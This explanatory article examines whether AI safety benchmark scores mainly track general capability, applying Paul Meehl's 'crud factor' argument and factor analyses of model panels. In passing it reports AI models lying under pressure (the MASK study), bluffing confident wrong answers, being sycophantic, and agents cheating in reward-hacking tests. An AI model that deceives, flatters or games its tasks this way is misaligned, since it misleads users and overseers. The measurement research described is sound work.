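# General capability as a crud factor in language model safety measurements

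## What are safety benchmarks, and why might they measure something else?

A safety benchmark is a fixed test for AI models, with a score meant to measure a safety property such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests or lack of bias. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to do well or badly on many tests at once, and scores on some safety benchmarks rise and fall with scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The main suspected cause is general capability, meaning whatever makes a model score higher on most of those knowledge, reasoning and coding tests at once. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar problem in psychology, where nearly every variable correlates a little with nearly every other, and called those correlations the "crud factor".

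Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored a record 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual questions, and presented this as progress on factual accuracy. The model also came first on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that poses 6,000 hard factual questions and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) suggested that the lead might point to a much larger model than its competitors, since factual recall correlates closely with size. But on the questions it failed to get right, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer. The news site The Decoder reported that its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same rate, so the new model could answer more questions correctly but was no more likely to decline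 when it could not.

A headline score can still rise when only the model's accuracy improves. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy, A, as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate, H, as the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. Its main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, or 100 × (A − H(1 − A)). If H stays at 0.88, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 1.88 points to the score, although the model bluffs just as often when it does not know the answer.

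The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved mainly on hallucination rate, which fell by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 55% against 56% for Gemini 3 Pro in the March 2026 standings from Artificial Analysis. By the formula, the drop in guessing is worth about 17 points. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 14 points on its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) attributed most of that gain to knowledge, since the model had the highest accuracy to date, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The two models made gains of similar size for nearly opposite reasons, and a reader could not have seen this difference from the headline score alone.

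### Benchmarks, capabilities and propensities

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. A safety benchmark has the same structure, but its phenomenon is a safety property. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Other benchmarks in the tracker measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and how well a model's safeguards hold when an attacker asks for help with chemical or biological weapons.

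Problems start when researchers treat a task as a measure of a phenomenon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they aimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions of targets such as "harmlessness" were often contested in benchmarks of alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

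A model that refused every request would get full marks on a benchmark that scored only refusals of harmful requests. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. This is a sensible fix, but it may also reward general capability. Telling a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject takes comprehension, so a model that reads more carefully could score higher with no stronger tendency to avoid harm.

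A capability is what a model is able to do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. In its formulation, more capability always makes success on a task more likely, whereas a propensity has an ideal range, and too much or too little of it leads to failure. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

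Not every propensity fits the idea of a band, since it is hard to see how a model could cheat too little, but regulation does use the broader distinction between propensities and capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires them to examine both, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that can emerge without explicit teaching.

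*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy. A model is inaccurate when it believes something false. It lies when it states something other than what it believes, intending the listener to take it as true. "Belief" here means only the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Under these definitions, a model can lie often or be honest regardless of how much it knows.

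Older truthfulness tests measure a mix of honesty and general capability. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models of the day were generally the least truthful, and attributed this to models learning false answers by imitating human text. Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed the trend. Because scores first fell and later rose with model size, they are hard to interpret as a measure of honesty alone.

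### Correlation across a panel of models

A model's size is one factor in its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train it. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training text. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that models improve smoothly at predicting text as developers increase parameters, data and compute in the right proportions.

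Researchers check whether a safety benchmark correlates with capability by running the same tests on a set of models, called a model panel, and treating each model as one data point. The invented panel below has five models and three tests, two of capability and one of truthfulness. The fourth column of numbers is calculated from the two capability tests.

| Model | Knowledge test (%) | Coding test (%) | Truthfulness test (%) | Capabilities score |
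|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | −1.9 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 45 | −0.7 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 40 | −0.5 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 50 | 1.2 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 65 | 1.9 |

A rank correlation compares how two tests order the models and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, through 0, for no overall tendency in either direction, to 1, for identical orders. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The knowledge and truthfulness tests rank every model the same except B and C, which swap places. With five models and a sum of 2, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

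Researchers often use the first principal component to combine many capability tests into one score per model. They first rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1. In the toy panel, if the five models are plotted with knowledge on one axis and coding on the other, the points lie close to a slanting line. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and a model's capabilities score is its position along that direction. This direction accounts for about 97% of the variation in the two tests, so replacing two numbers with one loses little information. The calculation is the same for a dozen tests, although the plot can't be drawn.

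*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to survey safety benchmarks and found that many correlate with capability. It defines a benchmark's "capabilities correlation" as the rank correlation between models' capabilities scores and their scores on that benchmark, where higher benchmark scores mean safer. The invented truthfulness test has a capabilities correlation of 0.9.

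Real panels can separate what the toy panel combines. The MASK study compared training compute with two scores across 27 models from five model families. Accuracy rose with compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty, the share of cases in which the model did not lie, fell (−0.60). A truthfulness test that combined the two scores would have hidden the decline in honesty. However, MASK does not count it as a lie when a model evades the question or has no consistent belief about it. If weaker models more often lack a consistent belief, they have fewer chances to lie, and some of the apparent decline in honesty could then be an effect of greater capability.

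### Confounders and construct validity

The five models in the toy table rank in the same order on coding and truthfulness, so the models that write better code are also more truthful. A confounder, a third factor that drives both measures, is a more likely explanation than coding practice making models truthful. For example, models D and E may have had more training compute, which improved everything. Coding and truthfulness would have a real link if changing the first changed the second while everything else stayed the same. To look for that link, a researcher could train model B on code until it matched model E's 60%, check that its knowledge had not changed, and run the truthfulness test again.

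Adding models to the panel does not remove a confounder, and the correlation in the table is not due to the small number of models. If compute raises both scores, another hundred models will show the same pattern and only make the estimate more precise.

While confounding concerns the relation between two measures, construct validity is the degree to which a single test measures the property its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, and both Kearns and Bean's group draw on that tradition. Lee Cronbach and Meehl wrote one of its founding papers in 1955. Psychologists check, among other things, that a test correlates with tests of similar properties and does not correlate with tests of different ones. A truthfulness test that correlates this closely with coding skill may fail the second check.

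As a partial remedy, when a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score. Only 53% of the articles in their review included any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure.

This matters for a very common kind of research finding, that models with more of X have less of Y. Suppose a theory holds that models which can better predict their own behaviour will be less sycophantic, and a study of thirty models finds this correlation. If general capability improves scores on most tests, self-prediction and resistance to sycophancy might well have correlated positively even if the theory were false, so the finding would be weak evidence for it.

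Meehl argued, about psychology, that where everything correlates with everything, correctly predicting the direction of a correlation but not its size gives a theory almost no support. Applying this argument to language models is an analogy, and it may not fully apply. Models come in families that share training data and methods, so thirty models may provide far fewer independent cases than thirty people would. Developers can also tune a model towards a particular benchmark, which may strengthen or break a correlation. And researchers can retrain a model and test it again, an experiment that psychologists cannot run on a person. How far Meehl's argument holds for models depends on how strongly their scores correlate with each other, and on whether the safety scores correlate with the rest.

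## Why did Meehl think that directional predictions prove so little?

Meehl wanted to know why theories in clinical, personality and social psychology so rarely make progress. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he observed that researchers test a theory for some years, get mixed results, explain away the failures and lose interest, without establishing or refuting it. One example was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers on it from the 1960s concluded that nobody yet knew how the risk-taking of real groups compared with that of individuals.

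Meehl listed twenty reasons why the human mind is hard to study, but he also put part of the blame on how psychologists test theories. Most of their theories make only directional predictions, such as that one group will score higher than another or that two measures will correlate positively. If a statistical test finds an effect in the predicted direction, the researcher counts it as support. But Meehl argued in papers from 1967 to 1990 that a theory with no truth in it would often get such support too.

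### The null hypothesis

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) illustrates the usual procedure by asking whether girls have a higher average IQ than boys. Suppose a researcher tests 100 girls and 100 boys, and the girls average 5 points higher. The gap could reflect a real difference between all girls and all boys, or it could come from chance in which children took part or from errors in the test scores.

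The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. The researcher works out how often a gap of at least 5 points would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If that frequency is below a conventional limit, usually 5%, the researcher calls the difference statistically significant and rejects the null hypothesis. A study's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Larger samples, more accurate measurements and better control of outside influences increase power.

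A significant result supports a statement about averages, but a psychological theory contains much more. It may concern unconscious processes or early learning, with the difference between two averages as just one of its consequences. Meehl thought that researchers tended to confuse support for the statement with support for the theory. If chance would produce a result only once in a thousand times, they can feel almost that sure of the theory, though no competent psychologist would defend the inference if asked.

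The null hypothesis is also nearly always false in this kind of research. For two groups to have exactly the same average, everything that influences the outcome would have to be equal in both, or the differences would have to cancel out perfectly. Meehl gives the example of grouping schoolchildren by their fathers' religion and comparing how quickly they name colours. Although religion and colour naming seem unrelated, religion is correlated with social class, and class with vocabulary and eagerness to do well at school tasks. Children who attend churches with more colourful ceremonies may even pay slightly more attention to colour. The true difference could be tiny, but there is no good reason to expect it to be exactly zero.

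If so, a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis learns mainly that the sample was large enough. The theory's prediction could be wrong only about the direction of the difference.

### The 1967 paradox

Meehl noticed that better measurement makes tests of a theory harder to pass in physics, as it should in any field, but usually makes them easier to pass in psychology.

A physical theory typically predicts a number. Suppose a theory predicts a reading of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and any reading is equally likely if the theory is worthless. If the instrument is accurate to within 10 units, any reading from 30 to 50 fits the prediction, so a worthless theory has a 20% chance of passing. With an instrument accurate to within 1 unit, that chance drops to 2%, so passing is much better evidence for the theory.

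Some theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. A small, noisy study will often miss the difference between the groups, so such a theory may fail the test even if it guessed the direction correctly. A large, precise study will detect whatever difference there is, and there is nearly always some difference. As studies get larger and more precise, a worthless theory's chance of passing therefore rises towards one half, which is its chance of guessing the direction correctly.

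Meehl derived the figure of one half from an imaginary lottery. One urn holds psychological theories and another holds designs for experiments that compare two groups. Someone draws one of each at random, randomly labels one group "experimental", and arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a higher score in that group. That group really does score higher in half of the designs, so experiments with perfect power would confirm half of the predictions.

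No real field is this bad, and Meehl called the model preposterous, but he used it to set a minimum success rate. Real theories contain at least a little common sense, so with perfect statistical power they should predict the right direction more than half the time, even when their explanations are wrong. He compared this to a theory of weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April, which would impress few people.

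### The crud factor

The lottery argument requires only that nearly every comparison have a non-zero difference. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) supports this with data that Meehl and his colleague David Lykken analysed in the 1960s. In 1966 a state testing programme surveyed 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors about their families, schools, plans and hobbies. Meehl and Lykken took 15 variables from the survey and tested all 105 pairs for a relationship. Every relationship was statistically significant, and for 96% of them the probability of such a result by chance was below one in a million.

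They then split the hobbies and school clubs into separate yes-or-no variables, which gave 45 variables and 990 pairs. This time 92% of the pairs were significantly related. The typical variable was significantly related to 41 of the other 44. Some findings were easy to explain and others were baffling. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist, and 83% of Baptist children said they enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutherans.

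Meehl found a similar pattern in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 550 statements that people mark as true or false of themselves. Its designers included only about 60 of the statements hoping to separate men from women. But in answers from roughly 25,000 patients of each sex at the Mayo Clinic, 507 of the 550 statements showed a significant difference between the sexes, including statements about liking poetry, teasing animals and having warm hands and feet.

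Sampling error can't account for this. If none of the 990 pairs in the Minnesota survey had been related, a test at the 5% level would have flagged about 50 of them, but Meehl and Lykken found about 910. Having many variables isn't enough to produce such correlations either. *Everything Is Correlated*, an online anthology of writing on the subject, includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables measured on 1,000 cases, in which only 0.2% of the correlations were larger than 0.1 in either direction.

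These correlations are facts about the population, and each has causes, though often complicated ones. In another 1990 paper, excerpted in the same anthology, Meehl recalls that researchers in the 1920s found slightly lower IQs among people with more tooth decay. Some hygienists concluded that toxins from bad teeth were lowering intelligence. The correlation was real, but the theory was wrong. The accepted explanation now is that tooth decay and IQ are both related to social class.

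Later studies found much the same thing in other data. In 2004, the psychologist Niels Waller tested Meehl's lottery on MMPI answers from 81,485 people, in a study also included in *Everything Is Correlated*. A computer picked statements at random and randomly guessed whether men or women would agree with them more. About 46% of the guesses were right and statistically significant, close to Meehl's one half. In a 2007 study of 4,286 British women, 54% of the 4,560 pairs among 96 social, behavioural and physical characteristics were significantly correlated, where chance alone would give 5%.

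In a 1997 chapter, Stanley Mulaik and colleagues objected that some of this evidence is unsurprising, because when the same people answer many questions, their answers will naturally be related. They also insisted that "the null hypothesis is always false" is an empirical generalisation that researchers should keep testing, not an axiom. Both points seem right, but most of the research that Meehl criticised also compares several measures taken from the same people, so it is exposed to these correlations whether or not they extend to everything else.

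### One success in three

A false theory's chance of success also depends on how strong the background correlations are and how many people take part. Meehl estimated this chance for a typical psychology study. His imaginary researcher picks a theory and two variables at random, then pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. Meehl assumed that the average correlation in the field was 0.30. (These are ordinary correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of ranks.) The calculation has five steps.

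1. The researcher splits people into a high group and a low group at the midpoint of the first variable. If the scores follow a bell curve, the high group averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the low group 0.8 below it. The gap is 1.6 standard deviations.
2. With a correlation of 0.30, the expected gap on the second variable is 0.30 × 1.6, or 0.48 standard deviations.
3. Meehl looked through several journals and found that a typical study had about 37 people in each group. In samples of that size, the standard error of the gap (its typical sampling error) is about 0.236 standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore a little over 2 standard errors.
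4. A directional test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.65 standard errors. The expected result clears this by a modest margin, which gives the study a power of about 0.64.
5. The researcher chose the direction at random, so it is right half the time. Half of 0.64 is 0.32.

A theory with no truth in it would therefore succeed about one time in three. Meehl's figure is six or seven times the 5% that many readers of a significant result have in mind as the chance of a false success. The 5% figure holds only if the true correlation is zero. If the average correlation is 0.40, the power rises to 0.86 and the chance of success to 0.43.

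The table extends the calculation to weaker correlations, larger groups, and the case where the researcher always guesses the direction correctly. The figures for correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in groups of 37 are Meehl's, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic.

| Average correlation | 37 per group, random direction | 37 per group, correct direction | 200 per group, random direction | 200 per group, correct direction |
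|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 17% | 24% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 19% | 38% | 47% | 94% |
| 0.30 | 32% | 64% | 50% | over 99% |
| 0.40 | 43% | 86% | 50% | over 99% |

These figures are rough because they treat every pair of variables as having the average correlation, whereas in a real field some pairs are much more strongly correlated than others. But they still show the paradox. With a correlation of 0.30, increasing the sample from 37 people per group to 200 clearly improves the study, but it also raises a worthless theory's chance of success from 32% to 50%.

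One objection is that nobody can define the population of all theories and all pairs of variables, so probabilities about random draws from it are meaningless. Meehl replied that ordinary significance tests have the same problem, because the 5% level refers to how often a result would occur across an endless series of imaginary experiments, which nobody can list either. A psychologist who accepts significance tests therefore can't consistently reject Meehl's argument on these grounds.

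### Why a random direction is too generous

Step 5 halves the success rate because it assumes the researcher picks a direction blindly. Meehl thought this assumption made the estimate too low, though he didn't try to calculate by how much. Real researchers have background knowledge and common sense, and can often guess which way a correlation will go even when their theory is useless.

This is easiest to see with tests of ability, which come close to what psychologists call a positive manifold, a set of tests in which nearly every pair is positively correlated. Suppose someone uses a mistaken theory of how children learn arithmetic to predict how arithmetic scores relate to vocabulary scores. The theory contributes nothing, but the person would almost never predict that children with larger vocabularies are worse at arithmetic. The predicted direction is right nearly every time, so the chance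 of success is close to the full power of the study. The "correct direction" columns of the table show roughly this chance. With 200 people per group and a correlation of 0.30, the worthless theory is almost certain to succeed.

Meehl expected something similar in research on mental illness and social skills, where good traits tend to go together and so do bad ones. He expected a roughly even split between positive and negative correlations only for certain political, religious and social attitudes, and he had doubts even there. Ability tests are the relevant comparison for language models, since most benchmarks test ability.

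Ordinary research habits can raise the success rate further. Many psychologists run a small pilot study before the main one. If the pilot shows no trend, or a trend in the wrong direction, they drop the idea. If it shows the right trend, they use its size to decide how many people the main study needs to reach significance. Each decision is sensible by itself, but where nearly everything correlates, a researcher who did this consistently with large enough samples could find support for a whole collection of false theories, and the discouraging pilots would go unpublished. Researchers and journal editors also prefer significant results to null ones. Meehl admitted that he had no firm data on how much these habits distorted the literature, only shows of hands at lectures, conversations with colleagues and his own files of studies he had never submitted.

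### Where the argument applies

Meehl limited his 1990 argument to explanatory theories in the softer areas of psychology that predict only a direction or a non-zero relationship and are tested with correlational data. The argument doesn't apply to purely practical predictions. If a certain response to an inkblot test helps a clinician identify patients at risk of suicide, the correlation is useful whatever causes it. The argument applies when someone offers the correlation as evidence for a particular explanation of suicide.

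He also excluded pure experiments, in which researchers assign people to treatments at random. Random assignment breaks the link between the treatment and the traits people already have, so social class, for instance, can't systematically favour one group. But the exclusion doesn't cover experiments that also depend on one of those traits. Meehl's example is a study in which researchers falsely tell some students, chosen at random, that they have failed an exam, to see whether anxiety affects introverts differently from extraverts. The researchers can't assign introversion at random, so any difference they find between introverts and extraverts could come from something else that goes with introversion.

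Meehl made a broader claim in 1967, which is harder to defend than his 1990 one. He argued that almost any experimental treatment would have at least some small effect, for example by making people more alert. Lykken continued to believe this. The psychologist William Oakes gave a counterexample in 1975, which *Everything Is Correlated* reproduces. In an American education programme, 13,000 pupils received special teaching in reading and mathematics for two hours a day, and their progress did not differ significantly from that of 10,000 other pupils. One null result can't prove that the effect was exactly zero, but it shows that a large sample doesn't guarantee a significant result in an experiment.

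In strict logic, a failed prediction should count for more than a successful one, because a failure refutes the theory, while a false theory can easily make a correct prediction. In practice, though, a prediction never follows from the theory alone. It also assumes that the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, that nothing else interferes and that the researchers make no mistakes, so a failure could mean that one of these assumptions is wrong rather than the theory.

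Low statistical power makes failures even harder to interpret. Suppose a theory is correct and implies a correlation of at least 0.35, but a study has only a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Meehl compared this to a chemist with a jar of litmus papers, 40% of which are the wrong kind. In 100 such studies, the true theory could have 60 successes and 40 failures. A false theory that benefits from background correlations could have the same record or a better one. Meehl therefore thought readers could learn almost nothing by counting the significant and non-significant results in a literature review.

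### Meehl's remedy

Meehl's solution was to make predictions that would probably fail if the theory were false. He preferred exact numbers, ideally with several independent estimates of the same quantity that researchers could check against each other. Approximate numbers were acceptable if the researcher stated the allowed error. A theory that couldn't supply numbers might still predict a range, the order of several results, or the shape of a curve. In the weather analogy, Meehl wrote that most psychological theories did little more than forecast rain at some point in April, whereas a good theory would forecast how many inches will fall on particular days.

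Predicting the order of several correlations can be harder than predicting their signs. Five correlations can be ranked from largest to smallest in 120 ways, so a random guess at the order has less than a 1% chance of being right. Predicting only that all five will be positive is easy in a field where nearly all correlations are positive. An informed guess about the order would do better than a random one, so a researcher whose theory predicts the order would still have to show that common sense doesn't give the same ranking.

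With a numerical prediction, better data make the test harder to pass. A theory might predict a correlation between 0.50 and 0.55. If that prediction is wrong, a study accurate to 0.02 is much more likely to show it than a small study whose estimate might be off by 0.2.

The remedy is difficult for a young science to adopt. Meehl conceded in 1967 that most psychological theories weren't developed enough to predict numerical values, and that it would be unrealistic to force them to do so too early. In this sense nobody was to blame for the reliance on directional predictions, but that doesn't make the evidence from them any stronger.

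A more common response is to remove the background correlations statistically. A researcher might measure social class and calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two measures after removing the part of each that a third measure predicts. Meehl doubted this was enough. In his other 1990 paper, as the anthology quotes it, he argued that social class often stands in for personality traits and other characteristics that nobody has measured. A partial correlation removes only what the researcher's measure captures, so the rest of their influence remains.

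### How large is the crud factor?

The argument depends heavily on the size of the background correlations. According to the table, a false theory tested on groups of 37 succeeds 32% of the time when the average correlation is 0.30, but only 9% when it is 0.10, which is close to the 5% that researchers expect.

Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate figures for the average correlation between unrelated variables, and later estimates have varied widely. Lykken suggested in 1968 that unrelated psychological variables would typically correlate at about 0.20. Meehl thought this might be too low, and pointed to the main scales of the MMPI, which correlate with each other at about 0.35 to 0.40. But those scales all come from a single questionnaire, and a shared measurement method tends to inflate correlations.

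Broader collections give smaller correlations. In an analysis included in *Everything Is Correlated*, William Starbuck and a colleague found an average of about 0.09 across 14,897 correlations from three management and psychology journals. Negative correlations cancel positive ones in that average, so the typical size, ignoring direction, must be larger. In the study of British women, the typical significant correlation was only about 0.08. By contrast, a classic set of ability tests had an average correlation of 0.28, even though the psychologist Louis Thurstone had deliberately made the tests as varied as possible. Correlations between ability tests are therefore fairly strong and their direction is easy to guess, which are the two conditions under which a directional prediction proves least.

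*Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) criticises how psychologists use the idea. It reports widespread confusion about what the crud factor is, and leaves open whether anyone can prove that it exists or estimate its size. Researchers mostly bring it up to dismiss effects that are statistically significant but very small, which makes it a convenient way to discard unwelcome results. *Travel Grant Report by Amy Orben* describes her reading of roughly 200 works that used and defined the term in many different ways.

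*On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes the crud factor as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are "nothing but noise". Meehl argued nearly the opposite, that the correlations are real and have causes. He also didn't propose a cut-off. A correlation of 0.40 may have nothing to do with the theory under test, and a good theory may predict a correlation of just 0.10. *The regression trap* quotes a definition from Orben and Lakens that is closer to Meehl's: causal structures connect all the variables in correlational research, and this produces real, non-zero correlations between them.

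Crud is difficult to measure directly because a researcher would need pairs of variables that no plausible theory connects, and Meehl's own examples show how easily a clever person can invent a connection. In *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, Ferguson and Heene (2021) used two large samples from aggression research to try to estimate a minimum size, below which an effect might well be trivial even if it fits the investigator's hypothesis. Other psychologists have since cited Ferguson's work for the suggestion that crud may reach a correlation of about 0.10 in some areas. That would be enough to produce a misleading result in a large study, but it is much smaller than the 0.30 in Meehl's main example. Meehl expected the size to vary with the subject area and the measuring instruments, so an estimate from aggression research can't be used for another field.

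## How many dimensions lie behind language model scores, and why so few?

Scores on ability tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and lower in deliberately varied sets of tests like Thurstone's. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73.

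Language model scores move together closely, and studies differ on how many numbers per model it takes to summarise them. Most find one dimension much larger than the rest. That dimension could be a single underlying ability, or it could just reflect which developers had the most money and computing power.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a general ability lay behind all of them. Factor analysis grew out of this idea. In its simplest form, it treats each test score as the sum of two parts:

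score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is something all the tests share but nobody measures directly. A test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder is everything specific to that test, such as confusing instructions or lucky guesses.

Suppose the scores and the factor all have a standard deviation of 1, and the remainders are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. Researchers calculate the correlations from the scores, then look for the loadings that best reproduce them. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor explains, which is 81% and 64% for these two tests.

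The capabilities score uses principal components, which are simpler to calculate than factors. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores with no separate term for variation specific to each test, so it absorbs some of that variation. Kearns points out that this amounts to assuming the tests have no errors of their own. A component also tends to explain more of the variance than a factor, especially when there are few tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.60, a single factor explains 60% of the variance regardless of the number of tests, while the first component explains 63% with twelve tests, 70% with four and 80% with two.

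Some studies instead report a factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out whatever is specific to each test. This raises the percentage, so figures from different studies are often not comparable.

If one factor isn't enough, researchers add more. Many different sets of factors then reproduce the correlations equally well, much as a map works with its grid turned to any angle. Researchers usually choose a set in which each test loads mainly on one factor, and they often let the factors correlate. They then use their judgement to name each factor after the tests that load on it.

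Each added factor improves the fit a little, even if it captures only chance. To decide how many factors to keep, many researchers use parallel analysis. They generate random data with the same number of models and tests, and check how large the components are when the tests are unrelated. A component's size is its eigenvalue, the amount of variance it explains in units of one test's variance. They keep only the components from the real data that are larger than at least 95% of the random ones.

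Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each one model at one level of reasoning effort). The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, so it explained as much variance as nine and a half benchmarks. The cut-off from random data was 1.79. The second component's eigenvalue of 0.91 fell below its cut-off of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

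A second dimension can be real and still fail this test, because in a small panel chance alone can produce components as large as a modest real one. Ilić and Gignac cite evidence that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that language models have several distinct abilities. They analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which were comprehension (33% of the variance), next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). TruthfulQA and a test of social bias loaded on the reasoning factor, as did mathematics.

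The panel was very small for three factors, and the fit was poor (0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.90). But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50), which a single ability would not easily explain.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find abilities like those in a leading theory of human intelligence. They sorted their tests in advance into reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but a statistical model with these four factors gave no sensible solution, and one with a single factor fitted poorly. The model that fitted acceptably had a general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, a smaller factor for reading and knowledge, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. Larger language models tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation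 of 0.54 with the number of parameters), and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51, and a general factor can account for part of what correlated factors share. A model with several correlated abilities and a model with one general ability and smaller ones beneath it often describe similar data.

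In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggested several reasons why it might be stronger in models. Their tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so the scores contained little random error. The tests were also fairly narrow. None covered spatial ability, and the three knowledge scores correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. But even the six shortest tests correlated at 0.63 on average, which is higher than in people.

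Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict how future models would perform without the expense of training them. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third emphasised mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97% of the variance.

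They also compared the components with training compute. The 77 models came from 21 families, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. Within a family, a model's position on a component follows a simple formula:

position ≈ a × log(compute) + b

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same amount. The values of a and b differ between families because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute. Within each family that had comparable compute figures, the formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component. The components also let Ruan and colleagues predict, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

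### Newer panels

More recent models show much the same structure. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

The same researchers adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people, with more mixed results. Across ten models, the overall score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, finding the missing piece of a visual pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. This may be a real exception, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

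Zhu asked whether benchmarks of economically valuable work, such as professional tasks and customer service, measure anything beyond general capability. The average correlation among the twelve benchmarks studied was 0.79, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then tried to predict each economic benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement remained when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, but it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate here than linear methods.

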